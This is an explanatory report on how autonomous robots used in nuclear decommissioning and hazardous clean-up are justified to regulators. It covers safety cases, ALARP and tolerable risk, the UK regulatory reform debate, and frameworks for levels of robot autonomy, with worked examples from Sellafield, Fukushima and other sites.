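# Assuring autonomous robots in nuclear decommissioning and other hazardous clean-up

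## Why robots are used in nuclear clean-up, and what they do there

Nuclear decommissioning is the work of removing, treating and storing the radioactive material at a closed nuclear site and dismantling its buildings. At an ordinary power station, most of this follows a known order. Hinkley Point B in Somerset stopped generating electricity in 2022, and engineers then spent three years removing more than 4,900 spent fuel elements. Its new operator will clear nearly everything except a sealed store by 2038, leave the store for up to 70 years while the radioactivity inside decays, and then dismantle it. The programme lasts 85 years, according to nuclear-news' *New chapter begins in Hinkley Point B decommissioning* (2026).

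The oldest sites are harder because their designers did not plan for taking them apart. In Britain, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body now in charge of them, has only limited records of the waste earlier operators left on some of them. NDA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) puts the cost of the remaining work at £271.7 billion, up from £222.2 billion a year before, with the last of it done in 2145. (The headline figure in the accounts is £114.5 billion, because accountants count a pound spent decades from now as worth less than a pound today.) About 70% of the larger sum is for a single site, Sellafield in Cumbria. The United States has a bill of the same order, mostly from making nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, the Department of Energy still has 15 sites to clean up and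 expects the work to cost more than half a trillion dollars and perhaps to last until 2122.

These estimates are uncertain. But the British estimate rose partly because getting waste out of Sellafield's old buildings is taking longer than planned, and each extra year adds the cost of guards, maintenance and staff. Speeding up the work would therefore save a good deal of money, apart from any safety benefit.

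### A pond, a glovebox and a damaged reactor

Spent fuel usually goes under water first, because water cools it and shields people from its radiation. Sellafield's First Generation Magnox Storage Pond, an open-air pond from the 1950s, received fuel from the Magnox stations, Britain's first family of power reactors. It processed 27,000 tonnes of fuel, or nearly 2.5 million rods, according to Sellafield Ltd (2026), the company that runs the site. The fuel was supposed to stay for about 90 days, but in 1974 the plant due to take it next shut down for a long period, and the fuel corroded in the water. Sludge formed, radiation levels rose and visibility fell. Sellafield Ltd's *What is the First Generation Magnox Storage Pond?* (2026) explains that the pond was not designed to be emptied. Remotely operated underwater vehicles now map the pond's contents and gather fuel and debris into skips, while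 other equipment removes the sludge. The company has cleared sludge from almost a quarter of the floor and expects the work to continue into the 2040s.

A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with thick gloves fitted into its wall, so that a worker can handle radioactive material without touching it or breathing it in. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) describes a common job, which is to open a canister of old waste, tip out the contents and sort them. Nobody knows exactly what the canister holds or how contaminated it is until it is opened. Some items need to be cut up, and others bagged and repacked. The glovebox's windows are small and often clouded, and a sharp edge can pierce a glove. Engineers can push a robot arm, wrapped in a protective sleeve, through one of the ports that a worker would use, as specialists at Sellafield have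 now done in a radioactive glovebox, or they can build a new box with the arms already inside.

Even the layout of a damaged reactor is uncertain. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 hold 880 tons of debris, according to Ida's *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (2026). The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has so far removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total. Its latest job there is a half-year investigation with a robotic arm, which mostly involves looking around and cutting away rails and cables that block the arm's path, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

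### Dose and waste categories

The most obvious reason to send a robot is to spare a person the radiation dose. Dose is measured in millisieverts, a unit that accounts for the energy radiation deposits in the body, the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. This gives a single measure of the long-term risk, mainly of cancer. A chest X-ray gives a patient 0.01 to 0.02 millisieverts. The average person in Britain receives a little under 3 millisieverts a year from all sources, most of them natural, and the law there normally limits a radiation worker to 20 a year.

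Radiation beside the fuel pool of Fukushima's No. 2 reactor reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts per hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). A worker standing there would reach the British annual dose limit in four to seven hours. TEPCO therefore lifts the fuel with a remotely controlled crane.

Britain sorts radioactive waste into categories that determine where it may go. Low-level waste contains no more than 4 billion becquerels (atomic decays per second) of alpha activity per tonne, and no more than 12 billion of beta and gamma activity. Much of it is rubble, pipework and used protective clothing. Intermediate-level waste, such as the pond sludge at Sellafield, exceeds one of those limits but gives off so little heat that the designers of a store don't have to allow for it.

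The label given to waste determines where it goes. About 92% of the low-level waste from the ponds at Sizewell A in Suffolk has gone to permitted landfill sites (nuclear-news, *CORWM visits Sizewell A and Sizewell B*, 2026). The station's intermediate-level waste goes to an interim store and, like other such waste in England, must then wait for a deep disposal facility, which NDA assumes will open in the 2050s. Sending waste down a route meant for a different category is called misconsignment. Someone may have to dig up waste that was too radioactive for the landfill it went to. Misconsignment can also send clean rubble to an expensive store, where it takes up space for decades. A robot that sorts waste could repeat either mistake many times before anyone checks.

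### What can go wrong around the machine

Radiation damages robots too. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin point out that the longer a robot arm works close to radioactive material, the more likely its performance is to degrade, and a failed robot adds to the radioactive waste and may block the next robot.

Airborne contamination is a separate danger from the radiation given off by solid waste. Cutting or dropping dry waste can raise radioactive dust, and anyone who breathes it in then has a source of radiation inside their body. Walls, seals and ventilation keep the dust in, but a robot arm is strong enough to break them. Even a clumsy grip on a sharp object, which would only scratch most robot arms, can tear the protective sleeve on an arm in a glovebox or, at worst, breach the containment.

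Fire is another hazard, because the magnesium alloy cladding on Magnox fuel gives off hydrogen as it corrodes in water, and a motor or cutting tool can ignite the gas where it collects. In *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*, Suzuki (2026) describes how a hydrogen explosion in 2011 left the upper floors of the No. 1 reactor building covered in wreckage. The wreckage is still there, in the same part of the building as a pool holding 392 spent fuel assemblies, and it must be cleared without falling on the fuel.

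Poor visibility and poor records make all of these worse. A manager on a project to clear several Magnox ponds told NDA that the equipment stirs up the water, which makes it hard to know exactly what is in the ponds, and that there turned out to be more sludge and debris than expected. That team could have used remotely operated vehicles but chose long-reach hand tools, partly because its members already knew how to use them. From December 2022, divers worked in another Sellafield pond for up to three and a half hours at a time to reach small features that no robot was dexterous enough to deal with. The water gave them a good deal of shielding, according to World Nuclear News' *Dive team enters Sellafield pond*. Keeping people away from the hazard is a large advantage of robots, but manual work can still be the better choice, so the case for a robot has to be made job by job.

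### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

In remote operation, a person directs the robot's movements from a distance. At Sellafield, operators behind a shielded wall have used Brokk machines, which are heavy arms hung from a travelling crane, to suck up sludge and cut up large items in a side bay of the Magnox pond (NDA, 2019). The operator sees the sludge, picks the tool and moves the arm.

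Automation means that the robot runs a fixed programmed sequence. For example, an arm might check waste drums for contamination by wiping a swab over each lid, touching the same points in the same order every time. This works well as long as every drum is the same shape and stands in the same place. Old waste rarely meets these conditions, and *Teaching Robots to Handle Nuclear Waste*, a 2025 paper discussed below, says that conventional programming struggles to automate waste handling because the waste is unpredictable.

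An autonomous robot's software selects actions without a person choosing or approving each one. *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck, 2022) similarly describes autonomy as software making decisions without the need for human control. The NDA has announced a system to sort and segregate radioactive waste "remotely and autonomously" at Oldbury, a closed power station in Gloucestershire. It hopes the system will save hundreds of millions of pounds in storage and disposal.

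In the NDA's phrase, "remotely" refers to where the people are, while "autonomously" refers to who or what chooses the next action. A robot can be far from its operators and have no autonomy at all, and this is the usual arrangement.

No published count of nuclear robots by type of control seems to exist, so the claim that people still direct most of them rests on descriptions from operators and researchers, though the recent ones agree. *Teaching Robots to Handle Nuclear Waste* (2025) describes remote operation as widely adopted and heavily reliant on continuous human intervention. A planning facility that opened near Sellafield in August 2026, with a 360-degree display for up to ten people, uses remotely operated robots and live images from the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026). In power stations that are still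 running, even remote operation is limited, mainly because of safety concerns, according to *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026). Moves away from direct human control include a few first deployments, such as the one at Oldbury, and plans such as the consortium on AI robots for Fukushima that the Japanese government and TEPCO intend to set up.

The pressure to move beyond remote operation comes largely from its weaknesses. It tires people, and learning to control a single robot well takes years of training. *ASAP-MO* (2025) argues that overseeing a mixed fleet of robots, which a decommissioning job may well need, is more than a human operator can manage unaided. NDA also wants to halve, by 2030, the number of high-hazard decommissioning tasks that people carry out directly. If every robot needs a skilled operator's full attention, the supply of such operators will limit how quickly robots can take over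 these tasks.

### Who is responsible

The licensee, which British regulators also call the dutyholder, is legally responsible for safety on a nuclear site. At Sellafield, the licensee is Sellafield Ltd. The NDA owns the site and pays for the work, but it leaves managing safety to the companies that run its sites. The licensee has to produce the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity in a given place is safe enough.

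The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, judges that argument and can withhold permission. It tends to give permission for particular steps. At the Magnox pond, ONR allowed Sellafield Ltd to begin retrieving sludge in 2015, to export skips of zeolite (a mineral that had been used to filter the water) in February 2024, and skips containing fuel material in March 2025. A separate environmental regulator, in England the Environment Agency, controls discharges and waste disposal. A sorting robot therefore concerns ONR if it might hurt someone or breach containment, and the Environment Agency if it might send waste to the wrong place.

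Suppliers build the robots and the software, and usually know far more about them than the licensee does. Buying a robot does not transfer the licensee's duty to the supplier. This is awkward when the licensee has to explain software whose workings the supplier may regard as a trade secret or may not fully understand.

Other countries divide the work differently. In the United States, according to GAO, the Department of Energy generally regulates its own defence-related nuclear facilities while also cleaning them up, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the states regulate hazardous waste at those sites.

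### Chemical sites and contaminated land

Very little of this is specific to radioactivity. *Sellafield reveals £25m Windscale reactor decommissioning plans* (Shield, 2026) reports that a contractor will have to strip out asbestos as well as low-level and intermediate-level waste from one old reactor complex. The founding paper of ROBDEKON, a German research centre for decontamination robots, treats radioactive and chemical contamination together because both put clean-up workers at high risk in physically punishing conditions (Petereit, Beyerer and colleagues, 2019). The German research ministry gave ROBDEKON's first phase about 12 million euros between 2018 and 2022. That phase produced machines that measure contamination, handle hazardous substances or dig off contaminated layers of soil autonomously, according to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and one of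 the partners. DFKI's *Robotic systems for decontamination in hostile environments Phase II* says the second phase, due to end in November 2026, set out to combine autonomy, remote operation and people working on site, because the first had shown all of them to be essential. An excavator that misjudges where the contaminated soil ends raises much the same problem as a robot arm that misjudges a piece of nuclear waste. Fisher and colleagues tell each industry that its sector "isn't special", because autonomous software brings common problems to all of them even though the hazards vary.

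When a person operates a robot arm, part of the argument for safety rests on that person, who is trained, answers to a licensee, and may notice that the object in the gripper looks wrong. If the person no longer chooses each action, that part of the argument needs another basis to justify letting the machine decide.

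## What a safety case has to show

A safety case covers a particular job in a particular place, so a manufacturer can't sell a finished one with a robot, although the manufacturer's test results may go into one. The standard British site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for its operations and to identify the limits that keep them safe. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft new edition of the guidance its inspectors use, calls for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

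A claim is a statement the licensee needs to show is true, and it usually depends on several smaller claims. Evidence is anything a reviewer can check, such as a test report, a survey or a calculation. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. The argument is easy to leave out because a thick file of test results can look convincing without one.

### A small safety case for an inspection robot

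Suppose that a licensee wants to survey a sealed room with radioactive dust on the floor and an old steel tank of radioactive liquid in one corner. It plans to send in a wheeled robot that carries a camera and a radiation detector and chooses its own route. (The room, the robot and all the figures for them are invented.) One strand of the safety case might run as follows:

- Top claim: the robot can survey this room without exposing anyone to an intolerable risk, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
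- Sub-claim: the robot will not make the tank leak.
- Argument: the robot weighs 40 kilograms and its gearing prevents it from exceeding half a metre per second, so it can hit the tank with at most 5 joules of energy. The tank wall can take 50.
- Evidence: a report of impact tests on a steel panel of the same thickness, a recent measurement of the tank wall, and a test of the robot's top speed with its motors at full power.

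The tank would hold even if the navigation software drove the robot straight at it, so the argument does not rely on that software. The argument does assume that the tank wall is as thick everywhere as it was where someone measured it, and old tanks corrode unevenly. Under ONR's draft principles, the licensee should identify such uncertainties and allow a margin for them. Here, the margin is the tenfold gap between 5 and 50 joules.

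Other sub-claims are harder to support. For example, the licensee also has to claim that the robot will come back out, since a person may otherwise have to go in and retrieve it. This claim depends directly on how well the software navigates, and the strength of the tank does not help to support it.

### From options to safety functions

The licensee first compares ways of doing the job, including not doing it. ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a talk given at a workshop on nuclear robots, ranks the ways of controlling a hazard from first choice to last as removing it, substituting something less dangerous, engineered protection, rules for staff, and protective clothing. For the sealed room, the licensee would ask whether anyone needs the survey, and whether a camera pushed through an existing hole in the wall would do. It would also have to explain why a person shouldn't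 drive the robot. A good reason might be that the concrete walls block the radio signal. Convenience would be a weaker reason, because letting the software choose the route adds a way for things to go wrong.

Next, the licensee identifies the hazards of this task in this place. The robot could hit the tank, stir up dust, catch fire, get stuck or carry contamination out on its wheels. It could also report a wrong radiation reading, which could harm a worker who relies on it months later. The list of hazards would be different and much shorter for the same robot in an empty corridor.

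The licensee then sets safety functions, which are what must happen to prevent or limit each harm. ONR wants these described separately from the equipment that delivers them. For example, "keep any impact on the tank below 50 joules" is a function, and the low gearing is one way to achieve it. ONR suggests sorting the functions into three categories by their importance to nuclear safety. The more important the function, and the more the licensee relies on a piece of equipment to deliver it, the more reliable that equipment has to be.

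In the talk, ONR gave a simplified example of a crane lifting waste out of an old silo, where hydrogen can build up and ignite. Preventing that belongs in the top category. Passive ventilation is the main protection, so it must be Class 1, with a chance of failing when needed of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Argon gas, which keeps the hydrogen from burning, is Class 2, at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A programmable device that limits how deep the crane's grab can dig is Class 3, at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. ONR gave the smallest role to the most complex equipment, which is also the hardest to prove reliable. ONR's policy on AI (2024) takes a similar approach. Where conventional measures already control the risk, the licensee need only show that a failure of the AI could not lead to harm. If the AI performs a critical function, ONR expects a much fuller explanation of how it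 works.

### Tolerable risk

The licensee has to show that people can reasonably be asked to bear the risk that remains once the protection is in place. British regulators divide risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable in almost any circumstances. Those in the middle are tolerable if the licensee has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Those at the bottom are broadly acceptable. The ALARP duty still applies to them, but regulators will not press for further reductions.

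ONR puts numbers on the boundaries. A "basic safety level" marks the top of the tolerable region and a "basic safety objective" marks the bottom. For radiation doses in normal operation, the upper boundaries are legal limits: 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, explains where the public's lower boundary comes from. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. Radiation protection assumes that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5% per sievert, with no safe threshold. Dividing one by the other gives the dose:

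0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, per year

This is less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives anyway. For most robots, though, the risk that matters is an accident, and the licensee must estimate both how likely it is and how much harm it would do. With a new kind of software, the likelihood is usually harder to estimate.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

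A tolerable risk still has to be as low as reasonably practicable. Under the usual reading of the law, the licensee must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As a formula, the licensee may leave a measure out only if

C > D × B

where C is the cost in money, time and trouble, B is the value of the harm that the measure would prevent, and D is the disproportion factor. According to Fingleton, the practice in nuclear work is to set D at 10 for an installation at the basic safety level and at 1 for one at the basic safety objective.

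Suppose that the licensee could put a barrier around the tank for £60,000. Without the barrier there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills one of ten people working nearby, and with it the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. The robot will be in use for ten years, and the licensee values preventing a death at £2 million. (These figures are also invented, and a real survey robot should be far safer.) The benefit is then

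B = (0.001 − 0.0001) × 10 × £2,000,000 = £18,000

The barrier costs 3.3 times its benefit. With a factor of 10, the licensee would have to spend up to £180,000 and so must build the barrier, but with a factor of 1, the limit would be £18,000 and it could leave the barrier out. The risk in the example lies between the two boundaries, where the factor is a matter of judgement, so the decision depends on whether the chosen factor is above or below 3.3.

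The courts have not settled the test. Some judgments require gross disproportion, but in the Supreme Court, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding.

In practice, licensees seldom do this calculation. They mostly show that a risk is ALARP by following relevant good practice, which means standards and methods already proven on similar hazards. This is harder for an autonomous robot. According to ONR, as of April 2024 nobody in Britain's civil nuclear industry had used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function, so there was little established practice to follow. (ONR and the Environment Agency had run a trial in which a panel of experts drafted outline safety cases for two possible uses, and the results were published in November 2023.) Someone who proposes such a robot therefore has to argue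 more of the case from scratch.

### Best available techniques

ALARP protects people from accidents and from radiation at work. For radioactive discharges and waste disposal, the Environment Agency applies a parallel test called best available techniques. The operator must use means that keep the public's exposure as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. The best technique isn't always the most advanced equipment. If a sorting robot cuts the volume of waste slightly but uses large amounts of water that then need treatment, an older method may well be better.

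The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drafted with the industry and its regulators, explains that the ALARP test weighs only the risks and costs of the dutyholder's own business. The best available techniques test can include wider social, economic and environmental effects. If a robot frees up space in a national waste store, the Environment Agency can therefore count that as a benefit. ONR can't count it when judging whether the licensee has met the ALARP duty, although it can consider some wider factors when deciding how to respond.

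### The argument from delay

So far, the comparison has been between doing a job with a robot and doing it some other way. But waste in a decaying building is dangerous while it waits, and this gives the supporters of robots another argument:

1. Waste left where it is carries some risk every year.
2. A robot would finish the job several years sooner.
3. No safer method would save as much time.
4. The risk that the robot adds over the whole job is smaller than the risk from the waste over the years saved.
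5. It is fair to add these risks together and compare the totals.

If all five are true, using the robot lowers the total risk even though it introduces a new one. Let r be the yearly risk from the waste, T the years the job would take without the robot, s the years the robot saves, and n the risk the robot adds over the whole job. The total risk is about r × T without the robot and r × (T − s) + n with it. Using the robot is safer if n is less than r × s.

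Suppose an old store has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a serious release, and emptying it will take 30 years by existing methods or 20 with an autonomous robot. The total chance of a release is about 3% without the robot and 2% with it, plus any risk the robot adds. The robot is worth using if it adds less than 1 percentage point over its 20 years, or about 1 in 2,000 per year.

This calculation assumes a constant yearly risk. In a real store, the risk would fall as the waste was removed, and if it fell steadily to zero, finishing early would have half the benefit. An ageing building would increase the risk. By the same reasoning, if nothing else happens in the meantime, two more years of testing the robot add 0.2 percentage points to the total risk, so the testing is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the robot's own risk by more than that.

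The Magnox Swarf Storage Silo at Sellafield dates from the 1960s and holds swarf, the metal cladding stripped from Magnox fuel, under water. It leaked in the 1970s and is leaking again. In June 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that contaminated water had been escaping into the ground since 2018, at a rate that would fill an Olympic swimming pool about every three years, or a little over two cubic metres a day. The regulators consider the present risk to the public low. Sellafield Ltd began removing the waste in 2022 and expects the work to last into the 2050s. It has no sure way to stop the leak until the waste is out.

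Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief nuclear inspector, told UK MPs that doing nothing about Sellafield's old ponds and silos is "not acceptable" because the facilities are ageing and the risk keeps rising. ONR has acted on this view through an arrangement called G6 (ONR, 2025), which was first used at Sellafield to speed up the reduction of hazards. It aims to make it easier for licensees and regulators to challenge each other.

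The silo is good evidence for the first premise, since the harm from waiting has already begun. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because people direct the machines that empty it, and the leak doesn't show that autonomous machines would empty the silo faster. Removing the waste is also dangerous, because digging into swarf can release trapped hydrogen. A robot that worked faster but dug less carefully could increase that danger in the short term.

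One objection to the fourth premise is that nobody knows n very well. Engineers can roughly estimate the yearly risk from an old building by looking at its concrete and history. For a robot with new software, a realistic range for n in the example might be 0.1% to 3%. At the low end the total risk falls from 3% to 2.1%, and at the high end it rises to 5%. A licensee who wants to use the robot has an incentive to pick a figure near the low end. ONR's draft principles allow inspectors who are unsure of a risk to focus instead on the hazard, meaning how bad the consequences could be. The licensee can respond by limiting the worst that the robot can do, as the low gearing did for the tank, so that the argument no longer depends on a precise value for n.

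The fifth premise is also open to challenge. If a robot breaks a seal, the people in the building that day breathe in the dust, while those who benefit from an earlier finish may be the site's neighbours in 2050. *Ways of Working* tells licensees and regulators to consider how risk is divided between workers and the public, and between present and future generations, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each group's risk. However, under ONR's principles no individual may bear an unacceptable risk, so a lower total risk cannot justify an intolerable risk to a particular worker.

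Neither objection defeats the argument, but together they mean that a licensee can't rely on the leak alone and has to give figures, or at least upper limits, for its own robot. The argument also assumes that the alternative is to do nothing, when it is often to carry on with slower machines that already work.

### Setting goals or writing rules

Britain leaves most of this reasoning to the licensee. The regulator sets a goal, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and the licensee works out how to meet it. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a panel the British government appointed to review nuclear regulation, says in its interim report that Canada takes a similar approach, while the United States and France have more prescriptive systems that require a specific method.

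The difference is a matter of degree. Britain's dose limits are fixed rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes named engineering standards into its rules for the safety systems of power reactors. But the Department of Energy, which is responsible for most of the country's nuclear clean-up, requires its contractors to prepare a "documented safety analysis" that has much in common with a safety case. The department lists acceptable methods for the analysis, and a contractor can use another if the department approves it.

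Goal-setting suits robots mainly because the regulator doesn't have to foresee the technology. ONR applies the same principles to AI as to any other equipment, so a licensee can propose an autonomous robot without waiting for a rule that covers it. Goal-setting also makes the licensee think about its own hazards, whereas a company that only has to follow a rule can do so without asking whether the rule fits its hazards.

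Supporters of prescriptive rules can point out that a company knows in advance what will pass, that an inspector can check it quickly, and that the outcome depends less on the individual inspector. Goal-setting needs experienced people at both the company and the regulator, and they are scarce. *Ways of Working* reports that companies can find it hard to know when "enough evidence is enough". Some respond by guessing what the regulator wants and then doing more than that. ONR has noticed the same habit with AI, and warns that preconceptions about what it will accept can rule out better solutions.

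Inspectors can also come to treat guidance as rules. When Hitachi-GE brought a reactor design to Britain, some ONR inspectors challenged how high its crane would lift fuel, citing a limit of 30 centimetres at Sizewell B, a reactor with a fundamentally different layout. One way to comply would have required a 230-metre ramp. According to Fingleton, ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after much extra time and expense.

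The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, is closer to the prescriptive end. It sets detailed safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, and requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. It excludes machinery designed for or used in a nuclear installation only if complying could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. The directive it replaces had a broader exclusion, for machinery built or used for nuclear purposes whose failure could release radioactivity. An ordinary robot arm bought for a French or German decommissioning site will therefore usually have to comply, and the site's nuclear safety rules will apply as well. The regulation does not apply in Great Britain, but British manufacturers will have to meet it to sell robots in the EU.

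### The dispute over caution

The Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, published its final report in November 2025 with 47 recommendations. It concluded that ALARP had come to require ever lower risks at ever higher cost, though it found no fault with the industry's safety record. Hitachi-GE, for example, added expensive air filters to the same reactor design to reduce the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. ONR tightened its dose objectives in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had hardly changed. Companies rarely push back, but the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less stringent earthquake protection on a new building.

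Defenders of ONR's figures reply that the objectives only mark the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more, and that licensees don't have to reach them. Fingleton answers that inspectors and licensees treat them as targets anyway. ONR acknowledges that industry and regulators have sometimes interpreted "reasonably practicable" in ways that led to disproportionate results, and Finnerty told a meeting of campaign groups that ONR broadly welcomed the recommendations.

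The UK government replied in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), which promises to carry out all the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. It seems to stop short of the Taskforce on gross disproportion. Fingleton wanted to replace the test with one of plain proportionality, which would take account of the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people affected and the cost. The government committed to defining "grossly disproportionate" in law, which could leave the test in place. As 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) points out, the test comes from general health and safety law, so replacing it could affect every high-hazard industry.

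The government also promised an expert panel to define tolerable risk for nuclear work by June 2026. It told the panel not to change the legal dose limits or the assumption that any dose carries some risk. In the United States, by contrast, the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to reconsider that assumption. *Radiation Protection* (Webb, 2026) attacks the commission's proposals and argues that the evidence shows existing standards already underestimate the risk to workers and the public.

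In July 2026, without waiting for the panel's findings, ONR (2026) proposed replacing its safety objectives with "regulatory focus levels", which it said explicitly are not targets for licensees. The level for a member of the public would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. On the usual assumption about dose, this corresponds to a rise in the yearly risk of death from one in a million to five in a million. ONR intends to revise the framework again once the panel has reported. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, which found that the official definitions of risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September and that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

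There is more agreement about the length of safety cases. The Taskforce wants shorter ones that the people running a plant can use, and the government complains that consultants write them to tick boxes for regulators. ONR issued new guidance in June 2026. In ONR's *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), its deputy director Colin Tait says the aim is to restore the safety case as "a practical tool". World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has since listed the guidance among its reforms in a letter to the Chancellor.

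In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked near hot pipework, a decades-old hazard that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review of the accident, criticised safety cases that were too long, written in obscure language, routinely outsourced and prepared without the people who operated the equipment. He also warned against safety cases whose authors begin by assuming that the system is safe. Shortening a safety case can therefore improve it, provided that the cuts remove repetition and preserve the search for hazards.

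The reforms are likely to help autonomous robots less than supporters of the reforms hope. The Taskforce's best examples concern air filters, cranes and small radiation doses, where engineers can calculate the risk and show that it is tiny. *Ways of Working* accepts less evidence when a risk is hard to distinguish from the risks of everyday life. A licensee first has to show that a new autonomous robot's risk is that small, and the robot's software behaviour is what the licensee knows least about. The reforms could also weaken one argument for robots. If inspectors stop pressing for very small reductions in dose, a robot whose main benefit is such reductions will need another justification, such as finishing the work sooner.

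## Levels of autonomy, and how real deployments were justified

How much a licensee has to know about a robot's software depends on what the software decides. The word "autonomous" is too vague to identify those decisions, because it could describe a robot that steadies its own legs or one that plans a whole day's work.

ONR hired Adelard, a British consultancy that specialises in safety cases, to help it think about this. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) sets out four levels, according to what the AI may do without a person's agreement. For a robot that sorts waste, they might look like this:

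- Information: the AI gives a person facts to use in a decision. For example, it displays the radiation reading for an object and lists similar objects from the records.
- Advice: the AI suggests an action, and nothing happens until a person accepts it. It proposes a container for the object.
- Limited control: the AI takes simple actions within set limits, and a person can step in. It drops the object into one of three open trays while a worker watches.
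- Full autonomy: the AI plans long sequences of actions that affect several systems, probably with little supervision. It opens the canister, cuts up whatever is inside and decides how to pack the pieces.

Strictly, only the last two levels count as autonomy, because at the first two a person still chooses or approves each action. At the advice level, a human is "in the loop" and must approve each key action before it happens. At the limited control level, a human is "on the loop" and can watch and intervene, but the system doesn't wait for their approval.

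Each level is hard to justify for its own reasons. When an AI only gives information, an omission can be much harder to notice than a wrong figure. When it gives advice, a person can usually check the facts independently but can't easily check the reasons behind a suggestion, and may come to rely on the suggestions too much. With limited control, an engineer can at least list most of the ways in which a robot with three trays could go wrong, even without being able to predict when it will. An engineer can't make such a list for a fully autonomous robot, because it can combine its actions in too many ways. Unless methods of assurance improve a great deal, Adelard expects full autonomy to make sense only where nothing the system does could cause harm, such as in an enclosed space where a robot can do no damage.

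### Autonomy and the cost of failure

That last example shows what the four levels leave out. A robot can have a lot of autonomy and very little opportunity to do harm. In CNSC, ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators set the amount of autonomy against the significance of a failure, which gives four regions:

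| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with people supervising or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3: an aid to designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: AI-optimised control and protection of a plant |
| Failure would have little or no effect | Region 1: a program that finds old drawings | Region 2: a robot that photographs an empty room |

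(The regulators give the examples in the top row. Those in the bottom row are invented.)

The boundary between the columns falls roughly between Adelard's categories of advice and limited control. Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether there is time to check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. There is in region 3, but in region 4 a check would take too long, even though it may be technically possible, so either the AI has to work properly or a more reliable safeguard has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

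It's easy to put a system in the wrong row. The regulators imagine an AI that studies maintenance records for a power station's turbines and decides which jobs the staff can drop. Its decisions could affect reactor safety, although they look harmless because turbines only make electricity. With less maintenance, the turbines could trip more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and each shutdown puts a demand on the systems that protect it.

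The scheme sets no numerical boundaries between its regions, and none of the three regulators has to accept a system just because another has. It does show two ways a licensee can make a robot easier to justify. The licensee can move it to the left by having a person approve its choices, or down by limiting the harm a bad choice could do.

### One machine, several levels

Adelard notes that a single system may show more than one level of autonomy. For example, an operator tells a four-legged robot to walk forward, but the robot works out where to put each foot. The same kind of robot can also operate at different levels on different sites. At Sellafield, people have steered one remotely, while at Trawsfynydd, a closed power station in Wales, a four-legged robot gathers data for the dismantling project autonomously, according to PoliticsHome's *NDA group launches £9.5 million partnership to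 revolutionise nuclear waste management*.

Some machines are designed to combine levels of autonomy. An expert group of regulators, operators and researchers, run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, collected ten cases of robots and remote systems. The agency's *Supporting the Implementation of Robotics and Remote Systems in the Nuclear Back-End* (2025) describes three such combinations. With "variable autonomy", an operator switches the robot between driving itself and being driven. With "human-supervised autonomy", the software plans a movement, and a person checks and approves the plan. With "shared control", a person drives, and the software adjusts or blocks some movements.

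The agency's example of shared control is a robot arm in a glovebox. Engineers can easily program the arm never to touch the window, but if it picks up a long tool, the tool can still reach the glass. Software with a camera could measure whatever the arm is holding and block only the dangerous movements, so the operator could move a stick parallel to the glass but couldn't turn it towards the glass. Calling the whole machine "level two" or "level three" would hide the fact that the operator directs the arm while the software can block some movements, so a licensee needs to give the level and the consequence of failure for each function separately.

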